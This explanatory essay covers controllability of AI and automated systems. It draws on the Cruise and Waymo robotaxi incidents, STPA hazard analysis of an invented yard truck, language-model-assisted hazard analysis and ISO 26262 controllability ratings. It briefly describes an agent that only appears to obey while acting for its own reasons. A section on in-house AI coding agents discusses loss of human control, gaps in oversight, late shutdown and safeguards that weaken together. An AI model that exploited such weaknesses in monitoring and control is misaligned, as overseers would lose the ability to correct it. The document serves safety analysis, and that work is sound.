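It can be hard to tell whether a system obeys commands or just happens to agree with them. Barrett and colleagues describe a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to flag chat messages about planned bombings. Because the agent flags the messages staff expect, they conclude that it follows their instructions, but it is flagging them for its own reasons. When staff change the instructions, the agent does not respond as predicted and begins to miss threats. Agreement over a long period is therefore weak evidence of control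 unless the controller sometimes asks for something the system would not have done anyway.

Evidence that a system can be controlled goes out of date if the system keeps learning. TR 5469 notes that a system that adapts during use can deviate from its original specification and may acquire entirely new functions. If a stop command worked on last month's version, that does not necessarily show that it will work on the current one.

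### When nobody clearly holds the controls

According to TS 8200, both the AI system and the external agent may be uncertain during a transfer of control. One controller may release the control points before another has taken them, which leaves nobody in control, or two controllers may hold them at once and give conflicting commands. Under TS 8200, the new controller's takeover can include a confirmation, but this prevents a period with nobody in control only if the old controller keeps the control points until the confirmation arrives.

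Emergency crews face a slower version of this problem when a driverless taxi is in their way. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a regulatory filing by SFMTA on behalf of the city's emergency services, describes how firefighters respond. They may first try to direct the car with hand signals. If that fails, they try to talk to the operating company through the car's external speaker or microphone. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it may release control to the firefighters, who then move it themselves. Until then, the people who most urgently need the car moved have no direct control over it.

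Speed makes unclear handovers more dangerous, because a fast machine can do more before people have settled who is in charge.

### When the controller cannot decide well enough or soon enough

Barrett and colleagues single out two differences between a human controller and an AI, one of which is speed. If events happen too fast for a person to react, the person has to act on a prediction of what the AI will do next, and predictions about a complex, fast system are likely to be poor.

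The other difference is in the breadth and depth of knowledge and reasoning. A controller who knows much less than the AI about a situation may be unable to tell a good decision from a bad one. Misjudging the AI's abilities is dangerous because controllers who underestimate it use safeguards meant for a weaker system, while those who overestimate it rely on it for tasks it cannot do.

Controllers may also know what to do but be unwilling to do it. A company may depend on an AI system for revenue, a city may depend on it for an essential service, and managers who staked their reputations on it may be slow to admit that it has a problem. People tend to depend on a system more as it proves useful, which makes switching it off more disruptive when something goes wrong.

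### When the intervention does the damage

A command can arrive, take effect and still cause harm. Safety engineers use the term "unsafe control action" for a command that leads to a hazard because it is missing, wrong, mistimed or of the wrong duration. Barrett and colleagues expect errors of timing and duration to be especially hard to deal with in AI, because of the difference in speed between AI and its human operators. In their chat-monitoring example, the intervention is too short: staff correctly take a faulty agent out of service, but then come to believe it is safe and put it back too early.

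Dependence on an AI system also adds to the damage caused by shutting it down. If a hospital has no other way to schedule its operating theatres, shutting down its scheduling AI would harm patients even if the shutdown worked perfectly.

### The case for adding a human supervisor

A common answer to all these hazards is to add a person who watches the AI and can override it. The argument that this makes the system controllable needs five premises:

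1. The supervisor can see enough of the system's state to judge it.
2. The supervisor knows better than the system when its behaviour is wrong.
3. The supervisor has the time, capacity and will to act before harm occurs.
4. The system receives the command and carries it out.
5. The intervention leaves people safer than they would otherwise have been.

If all five premises hold, the supervisor can prevent harm that the AI would have caused, and the system is controllable in the sense that matters for safety. Premises 1 and 4 are close to the two conditions in TS 8200. The argument's weakness is that hiring a supervisor does not make any premise true. Each depends on the displays, the workload, the command channel and the situation.

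In TR 5469's black ice example, the argument fails even though the driver is competent and the equipment works. The driver has time to act, and the car hands over control at once, so premises 3 and 4 hold. But the driver does not know about the ice, so premise 1 fails, premise 2 fails as a result, and the takeover makes the journey more dangerous. Improving the takeover mechanism would not help.

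A defender of human supervision could fairly reply that premise 2 is too strong, because supervisors only need to be right often enough when they override the car, not to be better drivers in general. But overrides happen specifically when the person and the system disagree, and one common reason for disagreement is that the system has information the person lacks.

How often the supervisor has to be right depends on the stakes. Suppose overriding needless caution prevents an average harm b, while overriding necessary caution causes an average harm c. If a fraction q of overrides is correct, overriding reduces harm on average only when qb > (1 − q)c, or q > c/(b + c). If a skid on ice does ten times as much harm as driving needlessly slowly on a dry road, drivers must be right in more than 10 out of 11 overrides (about 91 per cent).

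Designers can raise q by giving the supervisor better information. A message that the road is icy would probably have been enough here. TR 5469 also suggests a simulation that shows the supervisor the likely outcome of each option. According to TR 5469, a technical supervisor may not always be a feasible substitute for a person, especially where decisions are highly complex or a learning system has acquired new behaviour. Blocking the takeover would protect the driver on real ice but leave the driver unable to intervene when the car's ice detection is wrong.

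### The Cruise accident of October 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) used reports commissioned by Cruise to reconstruct what followed. The taxi hit the pedestrian at about 30 kilometres per hour and stopped 1.8 seconds later with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, it began to pull over and dragged her roughly 6 metres. It came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact.

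The observation link failed first. Cruise explained that the car had classified the collision as a side impact and therefore pulled over, whereas it would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision. A map error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. One of the car's cameras showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them.

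The decision link then had almost no chance to work. Nobody was supervising the car continuously. Remote staff connected to its video and audio within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved again without at least an override from those staff. The pedestrian's body made a wheel slip, which triggered a degraded mode that slowed the car to a halt. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

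A manoeuvre meant to protect people caused the dragging. Cruise had designed the car to pull over after some collisions to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stopped state. Because the car's reading of the collision was wrong, pulling over was worse than doing nothing.

Exponent, the engineering firm that Cruise hired, identified no hardware or software failure. However, NHTSA's *Investigation* (2025), the US road-safety regulator's closing summary, records that Cruise recalled 950 vehicles for a defect in the driving software. The two findings are compatible if failure means losing the ability to perform as required, as it does in TS 8200, because the software had never been able to recognise a person trapped under the car in this situation. Koopman calls such shortcomings "functional insufficiencies". Cruise told the regulator that the car would have stayed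 where it was with the updated software.

Some of the failures that night were poor driving rather than loss of control. Koopman points out that the car would have missed the pedestrian if it had braked when she entered its lane. Communication within Cruise was also poor. The remote staff, contractors in Arizona, seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but the crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning.

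### The Waymo stoppages of December 2025

The Cruise car moved without waiting for a person, but many of Waymo's cars caused a different problem by waiting during the San Francisco power cut of December 20, 2025. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that when a car requests confirmation from remote staff that it may cross a junction whose traffic lights are out, it waits until someone answers.

Some traffic lights had failed by noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo cautions that this count includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary traffic.

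Outsiders could not tell at first which link had failed. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), experts suspected that a loss of mobile phone service had cut the cars off from remote staff, which would have been a command failure. Smith considered this explanation, as well as the possibilities that the cars had rejected advice or that requests were poorly queued. Three days after the outage, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributed the delays to a backlog of requests. The later filing partly supports this. More than 96 per cent of the long stops ended with the car driving on by itself, which suggests late responses from remote staff more than faults in the cars, though a temporary loss of signal could have had the same effect.

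According to Waymo, the decision link broke because the controllers had too little capacity. The electricity grid had failed, but apparently nothing in the cars had. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having trouble.

According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide in March 2026. Even if all 70 worked at once, each would have about 43 cars. That may be enough on an ordinary day, but not in a surge. Smith notes that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to release particular cars first. This is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

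The emergency services had a telephone hotline for reaching Waymo, but it was overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times that afternoon and evening, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that Waymo blamed the surge in requests for slowing both the hotline and remote assistance, so the backup route to control failed for the same reason as the main one.

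Suspending the service did not immediately restore control over the streets. The largest number of reported incidents involving driverless cars came between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. SFMTA found 42 reported incidents that day, compared with six the previous Saturday. The agency believes the true number was higher, because staff put emergency work ahead of record-keeping.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Both changes should relieve the remote staff, but the second also moves some of the risk from the decision link to the observation link, because the cars rely more on their own assessment of dark junctions.

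### How control wears away

Waymo introduced its confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and says they worked well in smaller outages. As the fleet grew, they became a bottleneck. Barrett and colleagues, following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, call this pattern typical. Organisations grow complacent when nothing goes wrong, or keep an outdated picture of a system that has changed. Weaknesses build up unnoticed until an event exposes several at once. A long period without accidents may even persuade people to relax their precautions, although they may only have been lucky.

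On this view, an investigation that focuses on the triggering event will miss the main problem. Preparing the cars for the next power cut is sensible, but an earthquake or a phone network failure could overload the same staff. Barrett and colleagues recommend regularly auditing whether control still works, and reviewing how each significant change would affect control before making it.

On June 8, 2025, six months before the power cut, San Francisco dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times and spent a total of 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. The city has since asked the state to require operators of driverless cars to have emergency plans and to update them as their fleets and service areas grow.

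## How hazards to control are found

Hazard analysis is the part of the design process in which teams look for weaknesses before anyone gets hurt. Before October 2023, for example, Cruise's engineers could in principle have noticed that their car was able to drive off after a collision without anyone's approval. Teams usually begin by brainstorming and reviewing what went wrong with similar systems. Yu, Hulse and Irshad (2024) point out in *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* that AI-enabled systems may have little operating experience to review, which makes a systematic procedure crucial.

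System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one procedure for finding hazards. It builds on STAMP, an accident model that treats safety as a control problem. The standard manual for STPA is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a structure of controllers, list the commands that could be unsafe, and work out how each could come about.

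### Losses and hazards of a yard truck

In an invented example, a driverless truck moves trailers between parking bays and loading docks in a fenced freight yard, at up to 15 kilometres per hour, among people on foot. Learned perception software turns camera and laser-scanner data into a list of objects, and a learned planner chooses the path and speed. The brakes have their own on-board controller, with a separate power supply and no learned parts. One remote operator watches six such trucks over the yard's radio network and can send commands to any of them.

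A loss is anything that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. For the truck, the analysts might choose death or injury (L-1) and damage to vehicles, goods or buildings (L-2). A hazard in STPA is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if conditions in the surroundings are bad enough. This is narrower than the "potential source of harm" in IEC 61508. The truck has at least three:

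- H-1: The truck is too close to a person or object to stop in time (L-1, L-2).
- H-2: The truck moves while someone is working on it, or between it and its trailer (L-1).
- H-3: The truck stands where it blocks an emergency route (L-1, L-2).

Leveson and Thomas recommend keeping this list to about seven to ten entries and leaving out individual components. "Brake failure" does not belong on it because it is a cause of H-1, and an analyst who starts from one cause may overlook others. A dead radio link stays off the list for the same reason. Most hazards to control therefore appear later in the analysis, as reasons the truck could enter one of these three states.

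Analysts then reverse each hazard to get a safety constraint, for example that the truck must always keep enough distance to stop. They can add a second constraint for when the first is violated, requiring the truck to detect that it is too close to someone and brake. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a technical solution at this point, since that could lead analysts to overlook a better one.

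### Drawing the control structure

The control structure is a diagram of who can command whom. Controllers with more authority appear higher, commands run downwards, and feedback runs upwards. An arrow means only that a channel exists or will exist, not that anyone obeys the commands or that the feedback is accurate.

From top to bottom, the yard truck's control structure looks like this:

- The yard manager sets the speed limit and the number of trucks per operator, and receives incident reports.
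- The remote operator can give any truck a new route, and can start or end a stop. The operator receives video, position, speed and requests for help.
- The planner steers, sets the speed, and can also start or end a stop. It receives the list of objects from the perception software and the wheel speed from the brake controller.
- The brake controller applies the brakes for as long as a stop is in force, whether the stop came from the planner or the operator.
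- The wheels and trailer are the physical process that all the others control.

People on foot stand to one side of the diagram. They can see the truck and wave at it, but they cannot command it.

Leveson and Thomas remark that drawing the diagram is sometimes enough to make a flaw obvious, and here it exposes two. The planner and the operator can both command the brakes, but the design doesn't specify what happens if the planner ends a stop that the operator started. A worker standing next to the truck may also have the best view of the danger but no way to stop the truck.

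The diagram should also record each controller's model of the process it controls. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) follows Leveson's earlier work in setting out four conditions for control. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the system's state, a way to observe that state, and a model of how the system behaves. The two conditions in ISO/IEC TS 8200 roughly cover acting and observing. The yard truck's operator could meet both and still fail because of a poor model, for example if they don't know that the perception software tends to miss crouching people.

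### Four ways a stop command can be unsafe

For every command in the diagram, analysts ask whether a hazard could arise from giving it, not giving it, giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or ending it too soon or too late. For each case where one could, they record the controller, the command, the kind of error, the hazard and the context. The context is needed because engineers would never include a command that was unsafe in every situation. It must describe the actual situation, not what the controller believes, because analysts examine mistaken beliefs in the next step.

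These are some entries for "stop":

| Kind of error | Remote operator | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Stop not given | Does not stop a truck that is heading for a person the planner has missed (H-1) | Does not stop when a person is in the truck's path (H-1) |
| Stop given in the wrong situation | Stops a truck on the fire lane while a fire engine is approaching (H-3) | Stops on the fire lane although the way ahead is clear (H-3) |
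| Stop given at the wrong time | Sends the stop when the truck is already too close to the person to brake in time (H-1) | Starts braking only when the person is nearer than the stopping distance (H-1) |
| Stop ended too soon or too late | Ends the stop while a worker is between the truck and its trailer (H-2) | Ends the operator's stop while a worker is still repairing the truck (H-2) |

Designers tend to assume that stopping is always safe, so they can easily leave the second row empty. The stoppage in Wuhan would belong there. The Cruise accident would belong in the last row, because the car ended its stop too soon.

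STPA is a worst-case method, so analysts keep an entry even if the design already has a safeguard against it. For example, they keep "planner does not stop when a person is in the truck's path" even though the yard truck has a separate brake controller. That controller brakes only when someone sends it a stop command, and in the worst case the operator is looking at another truck and does not send one.

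### Scenarios in which nothing is broken

Analysts then look for the causes of each entry. A controller may give an unsafe command because it has failed, because its decision rule is flawed, because another controller gave it a bad instruction, or because its model of the process is wrong. Analysts also consider why a correct command might not work, for instance because it was lost in transmission or the road was wet.

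Leveson and Thomas give the example of an automatic brake controller that is supposed to slow an aircraft after landing. The controller treats a wheel speed of zero as a sign that the aircraft has stopped. During anti-skid braking, the measured wheel speed can briefly drop to zero while the aircraft is still moving fast. The controller then stops braking, even though no part has failed.

In one invented scenario for the yard trucks, the operator's main screen automatically shows whichever truck last asked for help. The operator sees truck 2 approaching a person and reaches for the stop button. Just before the operator presses it, truck 5 asks for help and the screen switches to truck 5, so the button stops that truck instead. Truck 2 drives on towards the person (H-1), even though the screen, the button, the radio and both sets of brakes have all worked as designed.

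In the other scenario, the operator stops truck 2 so that a worker can disconnect an air hose. The worker steps into the gap between the truck and the trailer, which no camera covers because the designers aimed the cameras at the road. The video shows a clear path and the perception software detects nobody nearby, so the operator ends the stop (H-2). The design provides no feedback that would correct the operator's mistaken belief that the area is clear.

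Leveson and Thomas say that the most common mistake at this stage is to list single causes, such as "radio delay" or "sensor failure", instead of describing the whole scenario. In the screen scenario, the request for help and the automatic screen switch are each harmless, and the danger comes only from their combination and timing.

### What three older methods find on the same truck

Engineers who use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) ask how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. They often score each failure by its probability, significance and detectability, as *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes in a survey of methods for remotely operated ships. On the yard truck, FMEA would soon identify a stuck brake valve or a failed radio receiver. It would probably miss the switching screen and the worker in the gap, since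 neither scenario involves a failed part.

A fault tree starts from one unwanted event and works backwards through the combinations of events that could produce it. Suppose the unwanted event is that the truck fails to stop for a person in its path. This happens if the brakes fail (probability b), or if the planner misses the person (probability m) and the operator then fails to stop the truck (probability s). If these probabilities are small, the total probability is about b + ms. With b = 1/100,000, m = 1/1,000 and s = 1/100, the truck fails to stop about twice in 100,000 encounters.

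That value of s assumes that the operator's mistakes are independent of the planner's. But the operator watches video from the truck's cameras, so glare that hides a person from the planner may also hide them from the operator. If the operator fails in half of the cases that the planner misses, the total rises to about 51 in 100,000. Fault trees are good for exposing this kind of dependence, but only if someone identifies the shared cause, in this case glare.

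Leveson and Thomas object that such calculations treat events as random, although software and people do not fail at random. Yu and colleagues argue that a failure probability does make sense for learned components, because their performance is statistical. However, it is hard to calculate, since many hazards come from situations that were not in the training data.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team compares the intended design with possible deviations from it. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes it as structured brainstorming, developed in the 1960s, with guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse". A team applying these to the truck's stop command would consider too little braking, a late stop, or a stop that goes somewhere other than intended. A good team could therefore find the switching screen hazard. It would have more trouble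 finding the hazard to the worker in the gap, because in that case the cameras, the operator and the brakes all do what the designers intended. HAZOP also needs a clear design intention to compare deviations against, and a learned planner mostly has training data instead.

| Method | Starting point | Likely early find on the truck | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Each part | A brake valve that sticks | Accidents without a failed part |
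| Fault tree | One unwanted event | Planner and operator missing the same person | Causes that nobody thought to include |
| HAZOP | Each intended function | A stop that arrives late or at the wrong truck | Dangers in the intended design itself |
| STPA | Each command and its context | A stop that ends too soon | Purely physical effects, such as fire spreading between trucks |

The last entry comes from Leveson and Thomas, who acknowledge that a control structure does not usually show physical closeness or how a fire spreads. STPA also gives no probabilities.

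STPA's practical advantage over older methods is less certain than its manual suggests. Leveson and Thomas state that in every comparison it found all the causal scenarios that the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. But they developed the method, and they refer readers to workshop presentations for details. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2016), 21 students applied STPA, fault trees and FMEA to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. STPA covered more distinct software safety requirements, which supports the claim that it finds more. It also took these inexperienced analysts longer, which contradicts the claim of lower cost, at least for beginners. The experiment was small and did not show whether the extra requirements would have prevented accidents.

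For the yard truck, a sensible team would probably use STPA for the whole system and FMEA for the brake controller, because its parts wear out.

### From aircraft to AI

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tested whether STPA, a hazard analysis method from aviation and industry, also suits AI. They applied it to a model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a learning system that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. For each system they drew three control diagrams, which together ranged from data collection to everyday use. The steps of STPA needed few changes.

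Many of the unsafe control actions identified were outside the running system. Some were malfunctions, such as an insulin pump that does not release enough insulin. Others were poor design decisions or misuse, such as a badly chosen threshold for a safety filter. Still others were failures of communication between teams.

The sepsis case also shows that the direction of control can depend on a hospital's rules. An alert is feedback if doctors are free to ignore it, but it becomes a control action if the hospital requires them to act on it, because it then constrains what they do. The software can be identical in both cases, so an analyst who looked only at the model would miss the difference.

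Rismani and colleagues turned their experience into PHASE, a guideline for people without safety training, and four people tried a draft. The lead author did the analyses, then checked them against literature and with experts. This work shows that STPA is usable for AI, but not that it finds more hazards than another method would.

Later work focuses on the companies that develop the most advanced models. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, argues that without a systematic method, developers cannot be highly confident that they have found every significant risk. Barrett and colleagues added their list of AI-specific causes for analysts to work through.

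### AI coding agents inside a developer

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied AI agents that write code inside the company that developed them, using a generic company they reconstructed from public documents. Unlike the yard truck's analysts, they included loss of human control in their list of losses. They chose three other methods over fault trees and FMEA, because these look for failed components, and over HAZOP, because it assumes clearly defined process steps.

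Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) looks for gaps in a plan before anyone builds the system. AI developers do not publish such a plan, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from published safety frameworks, laws and similar sources. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in a control structure of 21 rows. The sources cover monitoring and access controls at length, and most of the gaps there concern whether the controls are sufficient. For example, a monitoring delay of 30 minutes may be too long for an agent that acts quickly.

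The sources say much less about who is in charge:

- Four control actions have no named person or team behind them: looking after access policies, assessing catastrophic risk, reporting incidents, and pausing or restricting the AI.
- Four enforcement mechanisms, including sandboxes and lists of permitted commands, have no stated author for the rules they enforce.
- One named controller may expand the use of a model, but there is no counterpart with the authority to reduce it.

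Carlucci and colleagues stress that companies may have filled these gaps internally. The 50 items therefore measure what an outsider can verify, not how many safeguards are missing.

In the STPA part, the control structure has an oversight team, a software engineer and the AI agent as controllers, and the company's code as the controlled process. One unsafe control action is that the oversight team shuts down the agent too late, after it has produced something harmful. The team may have seen the need in time but had to wait for an internal decision, or the warning signal may have been stuck in a queue. In both cases the shutdown command itself works, so testing it would not reveal the problem.

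The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), is for finding out how ordinary variation in everyday work can add up to a hazard when every control works as designed. It produced four patterns:

- **Correlated drift.** The same policies govern the developers, the agent, code review and monitoring. Exceptions accumulate, people remove alarms that never catch anything, and the volume of code grows while review rules stay the same. Each adjustment is reasonable, but all the safeguards weaken together.
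- **Model replacement.** A new model arrives overnight, while the monitoring is still calibrated to the old one.
- **Saturation of the code.** More and more of the existing code, tests and documentation comes from the agent. Reviewers use this material to judge what is normal, so the agent's biases can end up in the tests that should catch them.
- **Anchored review.** A reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with its code, and tends to check whether the two agree instead of judging the code independently.

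Correlated drift resembles the problem with the yard truck's fault tree. One set of policies may loosen all four of a company's safeguards while the company still believes that a mistake has to pass four independent checks.

Nobody has yet confirmed that these patterns occur. FRAM analysts are supposed to observe how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues relied solely on published descriptions. They did not rank their findings because the public record contains no data on frequency. They used language models to suggest scenarios and patterns, and discarded two patterns, one as unrealistic and the other as ordinary software quality management. FRAM assumes that everyone and everything involved is doing its best, so it does not cover an AI that deliberately works against its controls.

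### The cost, and using language models to reduce it

A thorough STPA is a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) warns that the number of entries can grow exponentially. For the yard truck, suppose six yes-or-no conditions matter to each command, such as whether a person is near or whether the truck is on the fire lane. These conditions can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways. If the truck's diagram has 12 commands, each with four kinds of error, there are 12 × 4 × 64 = 3,072 combinations to consider. Analysts can dismiss most of them quickly, but only if they understand the truck well enough to know which ones.

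The effort can still be worthwhile. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers identified defects over five months of part-time work. By the study's own estimate, doing this analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That estimate was made in hindsight, but the engineers' effort was small compared with the harm from four major incidents.

Researchers have also tried using language models for some of this work. *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), which reported an early trial on a water heater, noted that STPA suits this use because its guide phrases, such as "stopped too soon", are easy to turn into questions for a model. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) compared three ways of working with ChatGPT on cases including automatic emergency braking. Only the closest collaboration between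 expert and model identified hazards and causes comprehensively, and it took the most time and skill.

In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) argue for using language models for hazard analysis in ordinary software projects, where few developers do any. Their position paper has one worked example, a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They used GPT-4o to carry out a modified STPA, with people making the important decisions. Starting from 20 stakeholders, they listed 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. Working through all the losses took the model a few minutes and cost less than two US dollars.

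One team's most useful result for controllability came from examining its own design for monitoring a chatbot. The team had planned a dashboard, but nothing ensured that an operator would look at it regularly or keep paying attention after many false alarms. The team concluded that the system needed automatic alerts, a process for eliminating false ones, and someone to check in with the operator every month.

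Hong and colleagues' list of hazards is less convincing. Fifty is far more than Leveson and Thomas recommend, and one of the fifty is that the system "lacks a centralized dashboard". In strict STPA, that is a missing solution, not a dangerous state. Hong and colleagues deliberately searched broadly, but when a model produces a thousand hazards in minutes, people have a lot of sorting to do. They warn that developers may rely on the model too much, and that those without safety training may do a more superficial analysis. They did not compare their results with those of an expert or of a team without a language model.

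In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that runs STPA with language models, and applied STPA to tools of this kind to find out how they might mislead users. From this they derived 29 rules, 21 on how the tool writes an analysis and eight on safeguards around it, such as keeping a log. They then had the tool analyse its own design and counted how many of the rules came up. A pair of strong models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, covered 18 of the 21 writing rules and all eight safeguard rules. A weaker pair covered 12 writing rules and three safeguard rules.

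The models had the rules in their instructions, so they did not discover them. However, when the team varied the instructions, the models mentioned the most hazards specific to AI tools when given no rules, which suggests that they were not just repeating what they had read. The count relied on text patterns, which can detect that a topic appears but not whether the analysis is correct. An earlier, more impressive result disappeared when the team repeated the experiment with fixed settings. The clearest lesson is that the choice of model matters a lot. A company that uses such a tool should test it on a system whose hazards it already knows.

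### Whether analysts agree, and what they all miss

Two teams that apply STPA to the same truck may well draw different diagrams of its control structure. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) identifies this structure as a source of variation, since the rest of the analysis follows from it, but does not test how much analysts differ. Carlucci and colleagues expect that others working from the same documents would arrive at different structures and hazards. They defend these methods because they make an analyst's judgements visible, so that others can check them. This is a good defence in a design review, where colleagues can argue about the diagram, but a weaker one if a regulator wants to know whether a second team would have approved the same truck.

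Some differences are harmless. Leveson and Thomas explain that an analyst who mistakes a command for feedback will usually find the same problem anyway when searching for scenarios. An omission is worse, because if one team leaves people on foot out of the truck's diagram, no later step will add them.

Even measuring agreement between analyses is difficult. When Tetteh and colleagues first compared analyses by different models, their tool matched entries by identifier and reported 100 per cent disagreement between models that had only given the same controllers different names. They switched to counting shared words, but this still found 43 to 61 percentage points less agreement than a comparison by meaning. An agreement figure is therefore of little use without the method of comparison.

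It is hard to ensure that the analysis is complete. Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds of unsafe control action "provably complete", and software can make sure that nobody skips one. The tool by Tetteh and colleagues creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and kind of error, and the model must either fill it in or justify leaving it empty. But this covers only the commands already in the diagram, and it does not guarantee that anyone finds every cause. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) concluded that completeness depended on the participants' expertise and imagination, which is also the usual criticism of older methods. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way of writing scenarios, partly so that reviewers can spot gaps.

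A reviewer of the yard truck analysis could confirm that every command has four entries, but not that the diagram includes everyone who will ever need to stop or move the truck. For example, the diagram omits the fire officer who finds the truck blocking the emergency route. The team should therefore redraw the diagram, and not just add a line to the table, whenever a near miss involves a new person or command.

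## How hazards to control are ranked

A hazard analysis can leave a team with dozens of unsafe commands and many possible causes for each. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes risk assessment as the next step, which helps the team decide which safeguards to put first. Hazards ranked high get deeper analysis, stricter testing and often duplicate hardware, while those ranked low get only ordinary quality control. A hazard ranked too low at first therefore tends to stay low, because few people look at it again.

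Some schemes rank hazards partly by how well people could avert the harm, while others rank them by how much authority the machine has. The two approaches can rank the same hazards differently.

### Severity, exposure and controllability class

Under ISO 26262, analysts give each hazardous event three scores. Severity (S) is how badly it could injure people. Exposure (E) is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. The controllability class (C) is how likely the people involved are to avert the harm. An annex to the standard gives guide values:

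| Score | Severity | Exposure, as a share of operating time | People who could avert the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Practically never | Nearly everyone ("controllable in general") |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low | 99% or more |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% | 90% or more |
| 3 | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | 1–10% | Under 90% |
| 4 | – | Over 10% | – |

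The scores determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. The standard gives the levels in a lookup table, but *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that adding the scores gives the same result. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the total is 6 or less, or any score is zero, the event gets no ASIL and normal quality management is enough.

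One step in controllability therefore moves the result by one level. A fault that could kill (S3) in a situation that makes up much of everyday driving (E4) gets D if fewer than 90 per cent of people could avert the harm, C if at least 90 but fewer than 99 per cent could, and B if at least 99 per cent could. At the next step, C0, the fault gets no integrity level.

Adding scores has some logic because the guide values for controllability and the upper exposure classes are about a factor of ten apart. At the limits of the controllability classes, 1 person in 100 fails to avert the harm in C1, 1 in 10 in C2, and possibly everyone in C3. Adding scores on such scales amounts to multiplying probabilities, so each step changes the risk roughly tenfold. Design targets can also change tenfold from one level to the next. For random hardware failures, the target is below one dangerous failure in 100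 million hours at level D and below one in 10 million at level C.

For example, analysts studying automated lane centring for NHTSA found 153 possible malfunctions, 113 of which could lead to a hazard. They grouged these 113 under five hazards, one of which was an improper transfer of control between driver and system. They then assessed the hazards in 48 driving situations and gave each hazard the worst level it reached. According to the study, a potentially fatal hazard can still be rated level A or below if the situation is rare or drivers can easily cope.

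The same hazard can also get different levels in different systems. An unintended sideways movement may rank lower when a brake fault causes it than when a steering fault does, because the driver can still steer after a brake fault. The credit given for human control therefore depends on which controls still work after the fault.

### What twenty drivers can prove

The annex to ISO 26262 accepts a test with 20 valid trials per scenario as support for a C2 rating. The figure of 20 comes from an earlier European research project. If all 20 drivers cope, the annex counts this as evidence of 85 per cent controllability with 95 per cent confidence.

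The figure follows from a short calculation. If a proportion p of all drivers can cope, the chance that 20 randomly chosen drivers all do so is p²⁰. The lower bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

p²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.861

Twenty successes in 20 trials show that at least about 86 per cent of drivers can cope, which the annex rounds down to 85. The limit for C2 is 90 per cent, so even a perfect result in 20 trials is not enough. Reaching 90 per cent would take 29 successes without a failure, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. A single failure among the 20 lowers the bound to about 78 per cent.

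The test is hard to pass, which counts in its favour. If exactly 90 per cent of drivers can cope, the chance of 20 successes is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. Even a design that 99 per cent of drivers can handle fails about one time in five. A manufacturer that passes on its only run therefore probably has a reasonable design, but if it repeats the test with small changes until it passes, the result is much weaker evidence.

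For C1, the same calculation requires a test of 299 drivers with no failures. The annex acknowledges that such a test may not be feasible, so a C1 rating usually rests on expert judgement. C1 therefore tends to have weaker evidence than C2, even though it lowers the rank further, to two levels below C3.

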